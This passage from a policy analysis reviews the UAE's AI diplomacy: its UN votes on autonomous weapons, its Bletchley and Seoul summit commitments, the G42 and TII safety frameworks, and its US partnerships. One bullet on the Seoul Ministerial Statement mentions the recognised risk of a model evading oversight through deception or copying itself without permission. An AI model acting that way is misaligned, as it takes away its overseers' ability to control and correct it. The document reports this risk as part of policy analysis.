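Al Olama's other statements in 2026 suggest that the UAE still prefers light regulation, at least for civilian AI. In October, speaking for the UAE Government outside the UN, he said the country would not slow down on AI and called its position balanced.

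In Geneva, Al Olama also met Guterres and expressed support for UN efforts to build a global system for cooperation on AI. At a Security Council meeting that September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international talks on AI turn into "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). By then, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. The UAE can support UN cooperation on AI without contradicting the United States, its main source of advanced chips, but supporting binding UN rules would be harder.

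### Votes on autonomous weapons

The votes on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, are the best available check on the fourth position. The check is imperfect because the position concerns tools that states develop to harm or destabilise other nations, while the resolutions concern a type of weapon regardless of its owner's intent. A country could consistently support one and not the other. Still, a government that wants international rules on harmful AI tools might be expected to support talks about AI weapons.

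The UAE did not do so at first. On 1 November 2023, it was one of eight countries to abstain when the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the first resolution on the subject (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023). It abstained again when the full Assembly voted on 22 December (Human Rights Watch, 2024), three days after Sharaf told the Arria-formula meeting that progress would require "strong international policies".

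The resolution stressed the "urgent need" to address the challenges that these weapons raise, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. It asked the Secretary-General for a report on countries' views but did not ban anything. The UAE declined to endorse even this modest step, as did China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and a few others.

On 2 December 2024, less than three months after the date on the Stance, the UAE voted for the next resolution, according to the official voting record (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). It went further than the first resolution by setting up informal talks in New York in 2025, as Klare explains in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. China, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia abstained.

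The Stance may have led to the change, and the timing fits. But the Stance doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and the voting record doesn't show why the UAE changed its vote. It may have done so for unrelated military or diplomatic reasons.

There is less evidence of how the UAE voted later. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) referred to work by government experts "with a view to future negotiations", but the official vote summary gives only the total, not each country's vote. In October 2026 the First Committee called for countries to advance to negotiations on an instrument. Five countries voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The UAE therefore didn't join the United States in voting against, but it may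 have voted in favour, abstained or not voted.

| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstaining | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | In favour |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Not shown by the total |
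| 29 October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not against |

Two weeks before the 2026 vote, Al Olama said that major powers must reach a consensus on regulating AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*). His statement is more direct than the Stance, though it puts the main responsibility on the major powers.

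The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia preferred non-binding guidelines. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that on 21 November countries agreed to open a path towards an international agreement. It added that most governments wanted a legally binding one, but the United States, Russia and others that already have the technology were reluctant.

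The convention works by consensus, so no roll call recorded which governments wanted a binding treaty and which merely went along. The Geneva decision is therefore weak evidence of the UAE's position. Talks on a text should make that position clearer, because delegates would have to support or oppose particular restrictions, such as a requirement for human control over each attack.

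## What has the UAE signed and promised at AI summits and in alliances?

The Stance names three AI groups outside the UN that the UAE or its institutions had joined, but it doesn't mention the AI summits, the intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. By September 2024, the UAE had taken part in two of these summits and had agreed there to more specific language on safety than the Stance contains. The drafters may have preferred lasting memberships to one-off meetings, but the omission makes the UAE's commitments look vaguer than they were.

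### Three memberships

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group requires very little of its members. In 2023 the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Friends Group followed in May 2024 as a voluntary framework for countries "supporting the spirit" of that process, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). The code is for developers, so a government can join without any of its companies adopting it.

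The UAE was the only Arab country in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group when it joined, Arab News reported. Egypt joined in 2025, and by March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions. That month it published an action plan of voluntary projects (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Singapore planned a session on the risks of AI agents, and Thailand planned a workshop with the OECD, but the plan lists no Emirati body as leading a project. The UAE broke no promise by not leading one, but its membership is rather weak evidence of a commitment to AI security.

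The UAE has a more active role in the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, now called the AI Global Alliance. The alliance has more than 600 members from over 500 organisations, according to the Forum. The Forum's *Our Partners* lists Al Olama on the steering committee, which advises on and reviews the alliance's publications. The committee's other members include ministers from Rwanda and Singapore, executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Al Olama can influence the alliance's recommendations, but governments do not have to follow them.

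The third group, the AI Alliance, is an industry body that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023. Its Emirati founding member was the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, according to a list reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023). Organisations join by invitation and commit resources to open-source AI, according to the AI Alliance's *Join our community*. The university's membership fits the UAE's policy of releasing its Falcon models openly, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

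### The Bletchley Declaration

At the first summit, the UAE and 27 other countries, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, joined the European Union in agreeing to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing.

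At the Bletchley summit, the UAE accepted that an AI system might be dangerous because its developers failed to control it. The Stance contains nothing comparable, and its position on accountability covers only intended harm.

The declaration set out a shared agenda but imposed no obligations. Governments would build a common scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to match, while recognising that their approaches might differ. The UAE has taken part in the scientific work through the panel that advises the chair of the International AI Safety Report. According to IISD, an organisation that follows sustainable-development policy, the UAE is represented on the panel, which helps decide the report's scope and reviews drafts. The report summarises evidence for policymakers, so serving on the panel doesn't oblige the UAE to adopt any particular rule.

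### The Seoul statement

The UAE signed only one of the two main texts from the second summit, in May 2024. Leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including the UAE, and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

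The UAE and 16 other countries, including India, Switzerland and the Netherlands, signed only the ministers' text, probably because the leaders' session was a smaller meeting. The leaders' text includes a commitment to "protect and promote democratic values", which the ministers' text lacks, but there is little reason to infer that the UAE, a federation of monarchies, stayed out because of it.

The Ministerial Statement is the most detailed text on AI safety that the UAE had endorsed before it issued the Stance. Three of its points fill gaps in the later document:

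- **Human oversight.** The ministers listed "meaningful human oversight" among the principles of AI safety and security. This is better evidence than the Stance that human oversight is part of the UAE's foreign policy on AI.
- **Non-state actors.** The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors to develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons.
- **Loss of control.** They also recognised the risk of a model evading oversight through deception, or by copying itself without human permission.

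The ministers also accepted a role in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models that are developed in their countries and could pose severe risks. For the UAE, these would presumably include models from G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). But the statement uses weak verbs ("recognize", "plan to", "encourage") and has no procedure for checking whether governments acted on it.

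### What G42 and TII promised

The companies at Seoul made firmer promises than the governments did. G42 and TII were two of the 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models, at what level those risks would be intolerable, and how it would keep them below that level. If it couldn't, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, but the frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025 (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

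G42 met the deadline by publishing its framework on 6 February 2025, as Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) reported, and presented it at the Paris summit that month. Under the framework, G42 tests a model for hazardous capabilities at several points in its life cycle and applies stronger protections if the model crosses a threshold. The framework has four levels of safeguards against misuse and four against theft of the model. At the second level of misuse safeguards, for example, G42 would filter users' prompts and monitor the system in real time.

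G42 sets thresholds for two hazards, biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. It lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", although the UAE's minister had recognised risks of this kind in Seoul nine months earlier.

The best available comparison of G42 with other developers comes from SaferAI, a European nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

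| | G42 | Median of the twelve | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% |

G42's ranking is mainly due to governance, meaning who makes decisions in the company and who checks them. Its scores on the other three measures were close to the median, which was low.

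Stelling and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped G42 write the framework. They published their reasoning for every score, so readers can look for favouritism. But even a fair scorer would tend to give a good score to a document written with advice from the people who set the criteria. The scores also measure only what companies have written down, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score badly and be careful in practice.

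G42 had also promised annual transparency reports, and the first appeared in October 2025. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a review committee that can halt a project in extreme cases. At the top of the system is an executive council, which had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", suggesting it had not done much yet. The report is G42's own account, so it can show that the company has set up committees but not how they behave when a profitable product looks unsafe.

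TII missed the deadline. In December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit, TII, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI were among the signatories that still had not published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. TII's chief executive, Ray O Johnson, told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi had focused on AI research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". That general description does not fulfill TII's promise in Seoul to state publicly which risks it would refuse to take.

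TII's lack of a framework matters more because it releases its Falcon models openly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and switch the model off, but TII can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so it has to make any decision about severe risks before release. G42's framework reflects this by limiting possible open-source release to models at the lowest security level. Falcon may well be too weak to pose such risks, in which case TII could have published a short framework explaining why.

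The Stance doesn't mention the commitments that G42 and TII signed four months before it came out. These were probably the most concrete promises on AI safety that any Emirati organisation had made.

### New Delhi, Geneva and the 2028 summit

The UAE government made its main summit announcement at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, held from 16 to 20 February 2026. It said it would co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva with Switzerland and host the 2028 summit, according to a state news agency report carried by Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). These roles don't show whether the UAE endorsed the New Delhi declaration, nor does G42's presentation in Paris show what the government endorsed there. Bletchley and Seoul are therefore much better evidence of the UAE's views on safety.

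Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) confirms that the Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, but not the UAE's part in it. The description of the UAE as co-chair comes from the Emirati side. The claim is plausible because Switzerland and the UAE have worked together on AI before, including on their 2018 proposal for a group to study the technology. It is harder to judge how much influence the role will bring.

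The Emirati announcement gives no agenda, but its broad themes include innovation policy, global standards, the safe use of AI and its alignment with human values. It also presents the two roles as proof of "international trust" in the UAE's balanced approach, but governments may agree to a host because it has money and good conference facilities and wants the job.

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit and used it to obtain the commitments from the 16 companies. The UAE could similarly use Geneva or its own summit to ask which of those companies have kept them. It would be in a stronger position to ask if TII had published its framework by then.

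### Agreements with Washington

The Stance supports alliances to govern, secure and develop AI, in terms general enough to fit almost any partner. In practice, the UAE's most substantial agreements have been with the United States.

On 23 September 2024, the US and UAE national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, issued Common Principles for Cooperation on AI. The principles, included in the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), cover eight areas, from ethical research and training to clean energy for data centres. They are a statement of intent, and the two presidents told officials to develop a memorandum of understanding from them.

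Two of the eight areas matter more than the rest. The governments intend to align their AI rules in ways that safeguard national security and protect advanced technologies, and to support investment and "efficient licensing" for AI infrastructure. Together these look like the outline of a bargain in which the UAE protects American technology and the United States makes it easier to buy. This is much closer to what Sharaf meant by building trust with "strategic partners" than anything in the Stance.

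In January 2026, the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative for secure AI supply chains. That June, Minister of State Saeed Al Hajeri led a delegation to its second summit in Washington, along with Sharaf and representatives of G42 and MGX. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), the UAE "joined 35 countries" in a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities. The ministry describes the statement as a commitment to a trusted and inclusive AI ecosystem built on innovation, secure supply chains and resilient infrastructure. Its account contains no promise about testing models or limiting their capabilities.

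A month later, the UAE's ambassador welcomed the US decision to move the country to a more favourable export-control tier. The timing is consistent with the bargain suggested by the Common Principles, but it doesn't prove that Pax Silica led to the decision.

### Alignment or hedging?

Based on this record, the UAE may have aligned itself with an American bloc, or it may be hedging, which means keeping up ties with rival powers to avoid depending on one of them.

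The case for alignment is strongest on hardware. The UAE needs American chips, G42 said in 2023 that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, and Pax Silica is about supply chains. These choices are expensive to reverse, because switching a data centre from American to Chinese chips means replacing the hardware.

The case that the UAE is hedging relies more on diplomacy. The better evidence is its conduct at the UN, where it was more supportive of global cooperation on AI than the United States was and, unlike the United States, didn't vote against negotiations on autonomous weapons. The UAE also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China, and Al Olama shares a steering committee with a Chinese academic. Neither fact shows much independence from Washington, because the United States endorsed the same declaration and American executives make up much of the same committee.

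Many close American allies disagree with Washington at the UN, so such disagreement is not enough to show that the UAE is hedging towards Beijing. Neither is attending the same meetings as China. Stronger evidence would be a commitment with China of similar weight to Pax Silica, such as an agreement to supply chips or to develop advanced models together.

The UAE therefore seems to have picked a side on chips and supply chains while joining almost every forum open to it. The Stance is compatible with both, but the combination could become uncomfortable in 2027 and 2028. A summit chair usually wants as many countries as possible to sign the final text, so the UAE may have to find wording that both Washington and Beijing can accept.

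### Benefits for poorer countries

Supply-chain alliances mainly benefit countries that already have chips, capital or minerals to offer. The UAE has also promised to help countries that have less. The Common Principles include building AI capacity in developing countries, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa. When the UAE announced its summit roles, it said it would expand knowledge transfer and build capacity in developing nations, much as Sharaf had asked richer countries to do at the UN in 2023. Neither the principles nor the announcement specifies an amount of money or a date.

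G42, Microsoft and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi, partly to include the Global South in discussions of responsible AI. G42 expects it to become one of the world's largest institutes of its kind. The foundation could give researchers from poorer countries more say in these discussions, but it wouldn't provide the computers a hospital there would need to run a diagnostic model.

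The UAE also had an opportunity in the Friends Group, whose 2026 plan includes training for young people in the Global South and courses on AI infrastructure, led by bodies such as the World Bank and Japan's development agency. The UN Development Programme planned to help 14 governments with computing access and technical training through a project on African infrastructure. The UAE could have led or co-led a similar project at modest cost, which would have made the membership it advertises more substantive.

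The UAE's biggest financial promise in this area is a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa, reported in November 2025. The total doesn't show who benefits. Suppose the UAE gives a university $10 million for computers and engineers' salaries. The university can decide what to build, and it owes nothing. If the UAE instead lends a government $10 million to hire an Emirati company to build a data centre, the country may still gain a useful facility, but it also takes on a debt, and much of the money returns to the UAE. Both would add $10 million to the total. The terms of individual projects, and how much money has actually reached them, are therefore better measures of shared benefit than the size of the pledge.
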